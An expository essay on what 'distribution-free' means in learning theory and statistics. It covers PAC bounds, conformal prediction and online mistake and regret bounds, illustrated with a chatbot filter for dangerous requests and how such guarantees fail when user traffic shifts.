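# Two meanings of "distribution-free" in learning guarantees, and how AI safety arguments confuse them

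## What does "distribution-free" mean?

In statistics and machine learning, a "distribution-free" guarantee is a bound on error that holds whatever probability distribution the data come from. Statisticians were using the term by the early 1950s, and learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, has produced many such bounds since the 1980s. The term now appears in arguments about AI safety because nobody knows in advance what inputs a widely used system will receive, and a bound that doesn't require this knowledge looks like the right tool.

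A developer who writes "our error bound is distribution-free" could mean two things. One is that the bound holds for every distribution the data might have, provided that the cases the system meets later come from the same distribution as the cases the developer collected. The other is that the bound assumes no distribution at all, so it holds even if the later cases drift from month to month or an attacker chooses them one by one. Learning theorists normally mean the first, but a safety argument often needs something closer to the second.

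### A filter for dangerous requests

A chatbot might have a filter that screens users' requests before they reach it. The filter has to flag dangerous requests, such as one for help making a nerve agent, and let the others through. We write x for a request, f(x) for the correct verdict and h(x) for the filter's verdict, where 1 means "dangerous" and 0 means "harmless". The filter errs on x when h(x) ≠ f(x).

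A *distribution*, written D, gives every possible request a probability. It describes the traffic: so much homework, so much computer code, a tiny share of nerve agents. The developer does not know D and could not write it down. What the developer has is a *sample*, n requests with their correct verdicts, from which to build the filter. A *test case* is any request the filter faces afterwards, in the developer's own trials or in use. The *error rate* of the filter under D is the probability that it errs on a random request from D:

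> err(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x is a random request from D.

The D in that formula matters because an error rate depends on the distribution as well as the filter. Suppose the filter misjudges every request written in a certain simple cipher and gets everything else right. If one request in a thousand is in the cipher, the error rate is 0.1 per cent. If people learn of the weakness and half of all requests arrive in the cipher, the same filter has an error rate of 50 per cent.

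A theorem about samples also needs an assumption about how the requests relate to one another. The usual assumption is that they are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each request is a separate draw from one fixed D. A weaker condition is that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Suppose the developer shuffles a log of 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, then uses the first 900 to build the filter and the other 100 to test it. These draws are not independent. The first is dangerous with probability 50/1,000, and if it is, the second is dangerous with probability 49/999, which is slightly less. But the draws are exchangeable, because shuffling makes every ordering equally probable.

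I.i.d. requests are always exchangeable, but requests in their order of arrival may be neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable. If users start disguising what they want after the filter is deployed, the disguised requests will be concentrated at the end of the log, and an ordering that puts them at the beginning is much less probable than the one that occurred.

### The two senses written out

In what follows, the *first sense* of "distribution-free" is the one with a shared distribution. For the filter it comes to this:

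> For every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over an i.i.d. sample of n requests from D, the filter h built from that sample has err(h, D) ≤ ε.

Learning theorists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains that ε and δ cover different kinds of failure. The ε allows for errors on very rare cases, which a learner could rule out only by seeing practically everything. The δ allows for the occasional sample so unrepresentative that a sound method learns the wrong thing from it. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if a hundred developers each collected their own sample from D, on average at least 95 of them would get a filter that errs on no more than 1 per cent of new requests from D.

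Even in this sense, "distribution-free" applies only to the requests. The standard definition also assumes realizability, which means that the correct rule f belongs to a class of rules the learner knows in advance. Servedio wants some regularity in the verdicts because if a fair coin decided each one, no sample would help predict the next. Variants of the model relax realizability and allow noisy verdicts, but they still take the sample and the test cases from the same source.

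The *second sense* has no D in it. It comes in two common forms:

> For every sequence of requests and verdicts (x₁, y₁), …, (x_T, y_T): the stated bound holds.

> For every request x in a stated set S: the stated property holds.

Some guarantees cover every sequence of requests. For example, a filter that learns from corrections can be guaranteed to keep its total loss within a stated margin of the best fixed rule's, no matter who sends the requests or in what order. Other guarantees cover every text in a set, as when a filter provably flags every text within two changed letters of a known dangerous request. Neither kind can bound err(h, D), because the probability of an error on the next request is undefined without a distribution D. Dropping the distribution therefore changes what a theorem can bound, as well as the conditions under which the bound holds.

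### Why "for every D" leaves only one D

A guarantee "for every D" does not cover a change of distribution, although the phrase sounds as if it does. The sample comes from the same D that the error rate refers to.

We can picture the guarantee as a game between a developer and an opponent. The developer fixes a learning method and a sample size, which may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution D. The opponent then secretly picks any D, and cannot change it between the sample and the test, so both are drawn from the same distribution. "For every D" means that the developer succeeds whichever distribution the opponent picked.

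A guarantee that allowed the second pick would need a second letter:

> For every D and every D′, with probability at least 1 − δ over an i.i.d. sample from D, the filter h built from that sample has err(h, D′) ≤ ε.

No method can achieve this in any interesting case. Take two candidate rules that agree on one request, a, and disagree on another, b. For example, both rules might pass a question about baking bread, while only one flags a question about a certain pesticide. Let D produce only a, and D′ only b. The sample is then n copies of the bread question, whichever rule is correct. The filter's verdict on the pesticide question must therefore be wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule its error rate on D′ is 100 per cent. Choosing the verdict at random does not help, since it will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of the rules. So the two-letter guarantee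 fails for every ε below 1 and every δ below one half, however large the sample.

The quantifier allows any choice of the single distribution D. This is useful because some learning algorithms begin by re-encoding their inputs, for instance by replacing the yes-or-no features of a request with every short combination of those features. The re-encoding turns D into a very different distribution over a much larger space. Servedio points out that nobody has to redo the analysis, because the guarantee covers every input distribution. But the re-encoding applies to both the sample and the test cases, so both still come from the same distribution, though it is no longer the original D.

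### The word in mid-century statistics

Statisticians had the word about thirty years before learning theorists did, and they used it for methods that did without the normal distribution.

Much of classical statistics assumes that the data follow a curve from a known family, most often the normal or bell curve, and that only a few numbers, the parameters, remain to be found. According to van Dantzig and Hemelrijk (1954), in *Statistic Methods Based on Few Assumptions*, many nineteenth-century statisticians saw the normal curve almost everywhere. Karl Pearson and others then found that real data seldom fit it. They tried richer families of curves with more parameters, but these also proved disappointing, and statisticians turned to methods without parameters. Jacob Wolfowitz introduced the term "non-parametric" in 1942 for the case in which the functional form of the distributions is unknown,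 according to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (N)*, which cites the statistician H. A. David and the Oxford English Dictionary. "Distribution-free" was used as a near-synonym, and van Dantzig and Hemelrijk remark that people used both terms without defining them precisely.

The encyclopedia article *Nonparametric Statistics* illustrates a distribution-free method with seven made-up observations, the smallest −1.96 and the largest 6.95. If we assume the population is normal, we can compute a 95 per cent confidence interval for its mean, from −1.51 to 4.47. Without that assumption, we can still use the smallest and largest observations as the ends of an interval for the median. Each observation falls below the median with probability one half, so all seven fall below it with probability 1/128, and all seven fall above it with the same probability. The interval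 therefore contains the median with probability 1 − 2/128, or 98.4 per cent, for every continuous distribution. If the population is normal, however, this interval is less precise than the normal-theory interval at the same confidence level, whose expected squared length is about four fifths as great.

However, multiplying the seven halves together requires the observations to be independent. If they are all copies of a single measurement, the interval shrinks to a point and contains the median with probability zero, again for every continuous distribution. Some methods assume slightly less than i.i.d. data. The sign test, which counts how many observations exceed a proposed median, allows them to come from different populations, but it still makes the substantial assumption that they are independent and that each has an even chance of exceeding the proposed value.

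*A Note on Non-Parametric Methods*, Savage's 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, describes the aim of the new methods as making probability statements about random variables when "little" is known of their distribution. Savage admitted that "little" was hard to define, and listed some general facts one might still know, such as that a distribution is continuous or that it factors. A joint distribution factors into the variables' separate distributions exactly when the variables are independent, so independence could be part of the "little" that one knew.

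Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk treat inference as prediction, in which someone uses the observations already made to say something about further ones. In the simplest case, all the observations are independent and have the same distribution. "Without any such assumption," they write, "nothing at all can be done." Testing the assumption requires other assumptions like it. Many of the tests they discuss are based on the hypothesis that the joint distribution of the observations stays the same under every permutation, which is exchangeability under another name. They compare this to a lottery in which the observed values are written on tickets, drawn in random order and assigned to the variables, leaving the probabilities unchanged.

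Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk's "nothing at all" still holds for what they had in mind, a probability statement about future observations. It is too strong if it includes the second sense of "distribution-free", because mathematicians have since proved a good deal about arbitrary sequences. Those theorems concern, for example, the total number of mistakes a learner makes, or its loss compared with that of the best fixed rule.

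The name already bothered at least one specialist. Bradley (1960), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Tests*, a long survey for the US Air Force, called it "somewhat deceptive". The complaint was not mainly about independence. Many of these tests use only the ranks of the observations and ignore their sizes, and such a test does depend on a distribution, that of the ranks, which the statistician has to know exactly. It is just that this distribution follows from the set-up and needs no guess about the population. (It follows because, under the hypothesis of the test, every ordering is equally probable.)

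Bradley also notes that most of the tests still require random sampling and independent observations, but adds that these assumptions concern the method of sampling, so an experimenter can generally make them true by following strict procedures. An experimenter can't control the shape of a population. This probably explains why the name leaves out the sampling assumptions. For people running laboratory experiments, the doubtful assumption was the normal curve, and it was natural to name the methods after the assumption they dropped. The developer of the filter is in a different position, with full control over how to shuffle a log but hardly any over what users will send next month.

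The textbook chapter *Nonparametric Statistical Inference* explains "distribution-free" as making no assumption about the underlying distribution except continuity. This definition takes for granted that there is one underlying distribution and that the data are a sample from it. The British statistician David Cox writes in *Principles of Statistical Inference* (2006) that nonparametric models typically assume less about the form of the distribution, but "usually contain strong assumptions about independencies".

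### Valiant's model takes the word over

Tolerance intervals, one of the older methods, give a guarantee close to what learning theory later proved. *Nonparametric Statistics* describes guarantees of this kind, such as that, with probability 0.95 over the random sample, at least 90 per cent of the population lies between two of the observations. If those two are the smallest and the largest, a sample of 46 is enough for any continuous distribution. If ε is the missing 10 per cent and δ is the 5 per cent risk, this has the form of a PAC guarantee, with an interval in place of a learned rule.

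The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984 in "A Theory of the Learnable". He brought in computation, asking which rules a program could learn in a reasonable time as well as from a reasonable number of examples. The statisticians' term "distribution-free" was applied to the model with nearly the same meaning, still indicating that no named family of distributions is assumed. Servedio explains that people call the model distribution-free because the algorithm must succeed for any distribution D. The term distinguishes it from variants in which D is a particular convenient distribution, such as the uniform or the normal.

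An algorithm that knows nothing about D can meet this requirement because its performance is measured on the same distribution that supplied its examples. Suppose that a request for a particular nerve agent has a probability of one in a million under D. A sample of 10,000 requests will almost certainly not include it, so the filter may well get it wrong. But because the request is so rare, the mistake adds only one millionth to the error rate. If the request becomes common after release, the filter will still have learned from the old sample, and the same mistake will add much more to the error rate.

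Servedio gives other reasons for assuming a single distribution. The assumption matches the ordinary "train-and-test" practice of machine learning, and it fits the intuition that experience may be useful only in surroundings like those in which the learner acquired it. An animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat may find the knowledge useless in a rain forest. This argument supports the assumption as a sensible model of learning, while the arithmetic of rare requests explains why the theorems are possible at all. Neither is a reason to think that a particular system, once released, will keep receiving inputs from the distribution it was trained on.

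## How can a bound hold for every distribution, and which step needs i.i.d. data?

Requests too rare to turn up in the sample add little to the error rate. Proofs of first-sense guarantees make this precise without estimating D. They use an event whose probability has the same upper limit under every D, such as n draws all missing a region of probability ε. The limit holds because the draws are i.i.d., or at least exchangeable.

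### A test with no failures

Suppose a developer has finished the filter and tries it on n new requests from D, and it judges all of them correctly. Its error rate, p = err(h, D), may still be above zero. On any one request the filter is right with probability 1 − p, so

> Pr[no failures in n tests] = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. At p = 1 − δ^(1/n) the probability is exactly δ, so any filter with a higher error rate has less than a δ chance of passing. After a clean test the developer can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

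> err(h, D) ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 3,000 clean tests and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is just under 0.1 per cent. The formula depends on n and δ but not on D, so the bound is the same for a chatbot that serves schoolchildren and one that serves chemists. The 95 per cent confidence means that a filter with an error rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a filter that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many bad filters developers test.

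The first displayed line uses the i.i.d. assumption. Multiplying the probabilities requires the tests to be independent, and using the same p in every factor requires them to have the same distribution. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 requests, each reworded in 100 ways, and the filter treats all the rewordings of a request alike. Then there are only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. The bound applies to the filter in service only if users' requests also come from D.

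The developer must also choose the filter before the test. Someone who tries 1,000 candidate filters and keeps one that passes gives every bad candidate a chance to pass by luck. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, account for this by adding up those chances. With N candidates, the probability that some candidate with an error rate above ε passes all n tests is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below δ once n exceeds ln(N/δ)/ε. To rule out an error rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a single filter must pass about 3,000 tests, and one chosen from 1,000 candidates must pass about 9,900.

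### Learning a cut-off from 300 examples

Adding up the chances does not work when there are infinitely many candidates, as when the developer chooses a cut-off on a scale. Suppose a model already gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1, and a request is dangerous exactly when its score is at least some unknown threshold t. (This is the realizability assumption.) The developer has n requests with their correct verdicts and sets the cut-off at the lowest score among the dangerous ones. If none of them are dangerous, the filter flags nothing.

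The cut-off cannot be below t, so the filter errs only on requests with scores from t up to the cut-off. These are dangerous requests that it lets through. To bound their probability, start at t and move up the scale until the stretch covered has a probability of at least ε under D. Call this stretch the strip. (If all dangerous requests together have a probability below ε, the error rate is below ε too and there is nothing to prove.) If even one request in the sample falls in the strip, the cut-off is in the strip as well, and the part of the strip below the cut-off has a probability of at most ε. The developer is unlucky only if all n requests miss the strip, and the probability of that is at most

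> (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This is no more than δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For an error rate of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, 300 examples are enough.

The number does not depend on D because the proof measures the strip by its probability, not its length. The strip is short if D puts many requests just above t and long if it puts few there, but the developer doesn't need to know where it ends.

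The proof uses ε in two ways. It is the chance that a request in the sample lands in the strip, and it is also the most that ignorance of the strip can cost later. The two numbers are equal only because the sample and the test cases have the same distribution. (An opponent who picks each request after seeing the current cut-off leaves no strip with a fixed probability, and even this simple problem becomes hard.)

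Blumer and colleagues use the same argument for a rule with four boundaries. In their example, the learner must work out what "medium build" means from a list of men's heights and weights. The true rule is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet. The learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. They put a strip of probability ε/4 along each side of the true rectangle and show that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, which is about 1,750 for the same 1 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence.

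They also prove that no method can succeed for every D with fewer than ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. That is 297 here, so the 300 examples for a cut-off are almost the minimum. The proof uses a D with only two possible requests, one with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. A smaller sample has more than a δ chance of containing only the common request, in which case the learner can only guess about the rare one.

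### Rules with a finite VC dimension

The strip argument depends on the geometry of a line or a rectangle. For other classes of rules, learning theorists measure how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some rule in the class gives those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no threshold can label the lower of two scores dangerous and the higher one harmless. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points must contain the middle one. Linear rules that weigh k features have VC dimension k + 1. The class of all finite unions of intervals shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

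Blumer and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial classes and a mild technical condition, a class is learnable with a sample size that works for every D if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, any method that picks a rule from the class agreeing with all n examples will do, as long as

> n ≥ max[(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)].

This formula gives a sample size of about 8,300 for learning a threshold to within 1 per cent, compared with 300 from the strip argument. For a linear rule with 1,000 features, it gives about 8.3 million.

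To see why a finite dimension is enough, call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. The proof has to bound the probability that some bad rule fits the whole sample. There may be infinitely many bad rules, so the proof compares the sample with a hypothetical second sample of n requests from D, called the *ghost sample*. A bad rule that fits the real sample should still err on about εn or more of the ghost requests, and if n is at least 2/ε, it errs on at least εn/2 of them with probability above one half. So the probability that some bad rule fits the real sample is less than twice the probability that some rule makes no errors on the real sample and at least εn/2 on the ghost sample. This step needs the ghost sample to come from D, because a rule that often errs under D might never err under another distribution.

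The next step pools all 2n requests, shuffles them and splits them into two halves. The shuffle changes none of the probabilities, because i.i.d. requests are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Suppose one rule errs on k of the pooled requests, where k is at least εn/2. The chance that all k land in the ghost half is at most 2^(−k), and therefore at most 2^(−εn/2). This bound does not depend on D, because the only randomness left is in the shuffle.

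It remains to count the rules. Two rules that give the same verdicts on the 2n requests in the pile are the same for this purpose, so the proof counts patterns of verdicts. Thresholds can produce at most 2n + 1 patterns. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2en/d)^d when n is at least d, where e is about 2.718, while a class of infinite dimension can produce all 2^(2n). The result is

> Pr[some bad rule fits the sample] ≤ 2 · (2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

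The middle factor grows like a power of n and the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product goes to zero. For thresholds with 4,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the product is about 1.5 per cent, using the exact count of 8,001 patterns.

Learning can fail even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose a class shatters a set of 1,000 points and D is uniform on them. A learner with 500 examples has seen at most half of the points. For each unseen point, half of the rules that fit the examples assign 0 and half assign 1, so whatever the learner predicts, its error rate averaged over the possible rules is at least 25 per cent. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters a set twice the size of the sample, however large the sample is. So a guarantee that holds for every D still needs a restriction on which rules might be correct.

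### Conformal prediction and the rank of a new score

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, does not restrict the rules. It works with any model and produces several answers when one would be too risky. The most commonly used version is *split* conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it and gives the proof.

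Suppose the filter sorts requests into ten categories, such as fraud, weapons and harmless, and a trained model gives each category a probability. The score of a category is 1 minus its probability. The developer takes a *calibration set* of 99 requests that were not used in training and computes the score of the correct category for each. If the error target is 10 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new request, the system outputs every category with a score at or below the cut-off. This *prediction set* contains the correct category with probability at least 90 per cent.

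The proof ranks the score of the new request's correct category, which is not yet known, together with the 99 others. If the 100 requests are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same function produces each one. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the cut-off exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100, and ties can only raise that probability.

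With n calibration scores and an error target α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With only eight scores and a target of 10 per cent, k is 9. There is no ninth score, so the system has to output all ten categories every time.

The proof uses exchangeability only in the sentence about ranks. It makes no assumption about D or about how good the model is. A poor model still reaches 90 per cent coverage, but its prediction sets are large and uninformative. The model's training data can come from anywhere, as long as the calibration requests and the new request are exchangeable once the model is fixed. But a developer who uses the calibration set to choose between two models loses the guarantee, as Angelopoulos and his co-authors point out in an exercise.

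A guarantee that needs only exchangeability does not cover a change in the distribution of the traffic, because exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, as Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) note in *Conformal Prediction*. Exchangeability is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption because it allows dependence among the cases. This adds little for an infinite sequence, because by a theorem of de Finetti an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones, as if someone picked D at random and then drew every case independently from it. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, stresses that the two assumptions differ for finite sequences, but also reports a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that assuming i.i.d. data allows only a limited improvement on conformal prediction.

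### When users send something else

Take again a filter that errs only on requests in a certain cipher, and suppose such requests make up 0.05 per cent of the traffic from which the developer draws the tests. The probability that none of the 3,000 tests is in the cipher is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. If that happens, the developer reports an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent, which is correct because the true rate is 0.05 per cent.

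If people then discover the cipher and send 20 per cent of their requests in it, the error rate in use is 20 per cent, 200 times the reported bound. The theorem still holds, because it bounds err(h, D), which is still 0.05 per cent.

More tests would make this particular cipher easier to find, but the same problem would remain for less probable regions. After 30,000 clean tests the bound is 0.01 per cent, and the tests miss a region with a probability of 0.005 per cent just as often, about 22 per cent of the time. Users can send 20 per cent of their requests there too. Checking the test data would not help either, because the tests may have been perfectly i.i.d. The false premise is about the requests made after the developer ran the tests.

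The other guarantees fail in the same way. The learned cut-off may let through 1 per cent of the requests under D, and an attacker who finds out which scores pass can send nothing but those. In the conformal example, the new requests may all be of a kind whose correct category scores higher than anything in the calibration set. The new score then has rank 100 every time, and the prediction set never contains the correct category. (Some theorems do allow for a change of distribution, but they need a limit on its size as an extra premise.)

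People have objected to the i.i.d. assumption for about as long as they have used it. Jacob Bernoulli relied on it for his law of large numbers. Vovk cites a remark by Glenn Shafer that Leibniz told Bernoulli in letters that causes change, and so probabilities do too. Vovk has no doubt that the assumption is very limited, but is unsure whether theorists should start from it and relax it, or start somewhere else.

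### What the average runs over

Even when the premise holds, the guarantees describe averages. The 90 per cent in the conformal example is an average over both the new request and the calibration set, which statisticians call *marginal* coverage. But a developer has only one calibration set, and may use it for millions of requests. The developer therefore needs to know the *training-conditional* coverage, the share of future requests for which that calibration set gives a correct prediction set.

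For i.i.d. data without ties, Angelopoulos and his co-authors give the exact distribution of this share. With 99 calibration scores and a 10 per cent target it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. So a developer with an unlucky calibration set may have 85 per cent coverage from then on. A larger calibration set reduces the variation. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, cite a bound by Vovk with the same form as a PAC guarantee:

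> With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the share of future cases that the prediction sets miss is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 calibration scores and a target miss rate of 10 per cent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the prediction sets miss at most 11.2 per cent of future cases.

Exchangeability is not enough for this bound. Suppose the developer shuffles a log of 100 requests, calibrates on 99 and tests on the one left over. Every ordering is equally likely, so the marginal coverage is 90 per cent. But the 99 calibration requests determine which request is left, so the coverage given the calibration set is either 100 per cent or zero, depending on whether that request's prediction set contains the correct category.

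Something close to this can happen with i.i.d. data too, if the method doesn't set calibration data aside. *Full* conformal prediction refits the model once for each candidate answer to the new case, with that case and answer added to the training data. Bian and Barber construct an artificial learning algorithm for which, in large samples, the fraction of training sets that give almost no coverage is close to α, while the marginal guarantee still holds. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that full conformal prediction avoids the problem when the fitted model is not too sensitive to individual training examples.

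Users may want a stronger guarantee that holds for their own case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right 95 per cent of the time overall and never right for patients under 25, as long as they are right more often for older patients. *Per-case* coverage would require a 95 per cent chance of being right for each patient, given their age, history and symptoms.

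No useful method can guarantee this for every distribution, however large the sample. Suppose a method does, and the true distribution P gives every exact combination of symptoms zero probability, as a continuous distribution does. For any patient description x and any outcome y, however absurd, we can change P slightly so that each case is exactly (x, y) with some tiny probability η and otherwise comes from P. Under the changed distribution, patients with description x practically always have outcome y, so the method must include y in its prediction for x at least 95 per cent of the time. But if η is far smaller than 1/n, a sample of n cases from the changed distribution almost always looks just like a sample from P. The method can't distinguish the two, so it must include y under P as well.

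The same is true of every other outcome. The method therefore does no better than one that ignores the data and returns the set of all outcomes 95 per cent of the time and an empty set otherwise. Barber and colleagues state the result in terms of length, which for the doctor's range is infinite in expectation. This holds for every P of this kind, however smooth, because a method that must be valid for every distribution cannot exploit a convenient one. Texts are not continuous, but the argument works almost unchanged for any request with a probability far below 1/n, which includes most long requests.

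A developer can guarantee coverage for particular groups by naming the groups in advance and computing a separate cut-off from each group's own calibration scores. Each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. For example, promising 99.9 per cent coverage for requests about nerve agents requires at least 999 such requests in the calibration set.

Covering every possible group above a certain size is much harder. One way to get 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population is to require 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5 per cent of it. The prediction sets are then very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better. They get narrower sets by restricting the groups to a simple family, and the family's VC dimension again determines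 how much width the guarantee adds.

### A warning system for drivers

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares PAC and conformal guarantees for a system that warns drivers of danger. A simulator predicts where the nearby cars are going, and a score measures how safe the predicted future is. The system warns the driver unless the score is higher than nearly all the scores from past situations that turned out to be dangerous. By the rank argument, about 30 such situations are enough to keep the probability of missing a dangerous situation below 5 per cent.

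Luo and colleagues say that a PAC guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², while a conformal guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For a 5 per cent miss rate at 95 per cent confidence, their PAC formula gives about 600 examples. This overstates the difference, because the inequality behind the formula is loose when failures are rare. Under the exact formula for zero failures, 59 tests are enough if none of them fails.

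The rest of the difference comes from averaging. With 30 dangerous situations and a 5 per cent target, the method gives a warning unless the new score is higher than all 30. Averaged over possible sets of 30, this misses 1 dangerous situation in 31, or 3.2 per cent. But with i.i.d. data, about 21 per cent of such sets produce a system that misses more than 5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, a developer can claim only that the system actually built misses at most 9.5 per cent, the same figure as for 30 clean tests of a fixed filter.

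The PAC version assumes that all the training and test cases are i.i.d., while the conformal version requires only that each test case, taken singly, is exchangeable with the training cases. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with snippets of driving. Each training snippet comes from a different randomly chosen scene, while the test snippets all come from one new scene. The test snippets are not independent, because they share a road and its weather. But any one of them comes from a randomly chosen scene, just like the training snippets, so the conformal guarantee applies to it. If the new scene came from a country whose roads were not in the training data, neither guarantee would apply.

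Under the weaker assumption, each warning in a dangerous situation may have a 5 per cent chance of failing, yet all the warnings in one scene may fail together. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for a single driver, because most drivers never have more than one collision. It matters more to a company with a large fleet, which could see many failures at once. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

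## What can be guaranteed with no assumption about how the data arise?

A guarantee in the first sense no longer applies when users change what they send, because its proof assumes that later requests are exchangeable with earlier ones. Guarantees in the second sense don't need this assumption. Some limit the total errors that a system makes on any sequence of requests, provided it keeps learning from corrections. Others rule out one kind of error by a finished system on every request in a stated set.

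### Twenty mistakes at most

Learning theorists study arbitrary sequences through a game called *online learning*. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a request, the learner predicts its verdict, and the adversary reveals the correct verdict. The adversary may know exactly how the learner works and may adapt to all the earlier rounds. A bound that holds against the worst adversary also holds for less hostile users, including those whose habits drift or who send the same request every day.

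Suppose for now that some rule in a known class agrees with every verdict the adversary reveals, which is the realizability assumption again. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the number of errors the learner makes in any such game, however long it lasts.

If the class has N rules, a majority vote gives a mistake bound of log₂ N. The learner keeps a list of the rules that have agreed with every verdict so far, and predicts whatever most of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and the learner strikes them off. The correct rule always stays on. After M mistakes the list therefore has at least one rule and at most N/2^M, so

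> M ≤ log₂ N.

This is the *halving* algorithm. With 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million, it makes at most 20 mistakes, however many rounds the game lasts.

For the chatbot's filter, a class of this size could come from a list of 20 suspicious phrases. The developer does not know which of them are dangerous, and a request is dangerous if it contains at least one dangerous phrase. Each of the 2²⁰ subsets of the list gives one possible rule. An adversary can force all 20 mistakes by sending each phrase in a separate request and contradicting the filter every time. The resulting answers always match some subset, so no learner can guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes on this class.

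The bound has no ε or δ, but it does not restrict when the mistakes happen. The filter may make 19 mistakes in its first week and the last one five years later, on the most important request.

A mistake bound yields a first-sense guarantee too, if the requests happen to be i.i.d. Let the learner change its rule only after a mistake, so that it uses at most 21 rules in all. On 12,704 requests from a distribution D it makes at most 20 mistakes, so at some point it gets 604 in a row right with the same rule. The developer stops there and keeps that rule. A rule with an error rate above 1 per cent would get through 604 new requests with probability at most 0.23 per cent, and 21 such chances add up to less than 5 per cent. (This is a wasteful method. The direct count of Blumer and colleagues needs only about 1,700 examples for a class of this size.)

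The adversary in this game always reveals the correct verdict. A real filter that lets a dangerous request through may never be corrected, in which case its list does not shrink and it can repeat the mistake any number of times. Delayed corrections also allow more mistakes. Suppose human reviewers correct the filter once every 10,000 requests. Each batch containing a mistake still halves the list, so at most 20 batches contain mistakes, but the filter may err on every request in those batches, for a total of 200,000 mistakes.

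### When no rule fits

Real verdicts seldom fit any manageable class of rules perfectly. Without realizability the adversary can contradict every prediction, and there is no limit on the total number of mistakes. Theorists then compare the learner with the best fixed rule in the class, picked with hindsight:

> Regret = the learner's mistakes over T rounds − the mistakes of the best single rule on the same T rounds.

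Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, explain that the usual measure, expected loss on a new draw from a fixed distribution, no longer makes sense when the process that generates the data changes over time. They use "distribution-free" only for results about i.i.d. data from an unknown distribution, which is the first sense.

A learner needs randomness to keep its regret low. For example, a class might contain two rules, one that flags every request and one that flags none. An adversary can make a deterministic learner wrong in all T rounds by contradicting every prediction, while the better rule makes at most T/2 mistakes. Much lower regret is possible if the learner randomizes its predictions and the adversary must fix each verdict before seeing the prediction.

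The standard method, Hedge, gives each of N rules a weight of 1. In each round the learner picks a rule at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows it. It then multiplies the weight of every rule that erred by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. Let p_t be the share of the total weight on rules that err in round t, which is also the learner's chance of a mistake. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, the round leaves the total weight at no more than e^(−ηp_t + η²/8) times its previous value. The best rule, with L mistakes, still has weight e^(−ηL), and the total cannot be smaller than that. So

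> e^(−ηL) ≤ N · e^(−η(p₁ + … + p_T) + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

> (p₁ + … + p_T) − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and with the best choice of η the right-hand side is √(T ln N / 2). Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, cite a bound of this order for any finite class.

With 2²⁰ rules and a million requests, the learner is expected to make at most 2,633 more mistakes than the best rule, or about a quarter of one per cent of the requests. The theorem holds whether the best rule errs on 100 requests, which makes the limit 2,733, or on 300,000, which makes it 302,633.

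### The Littlestone dimension

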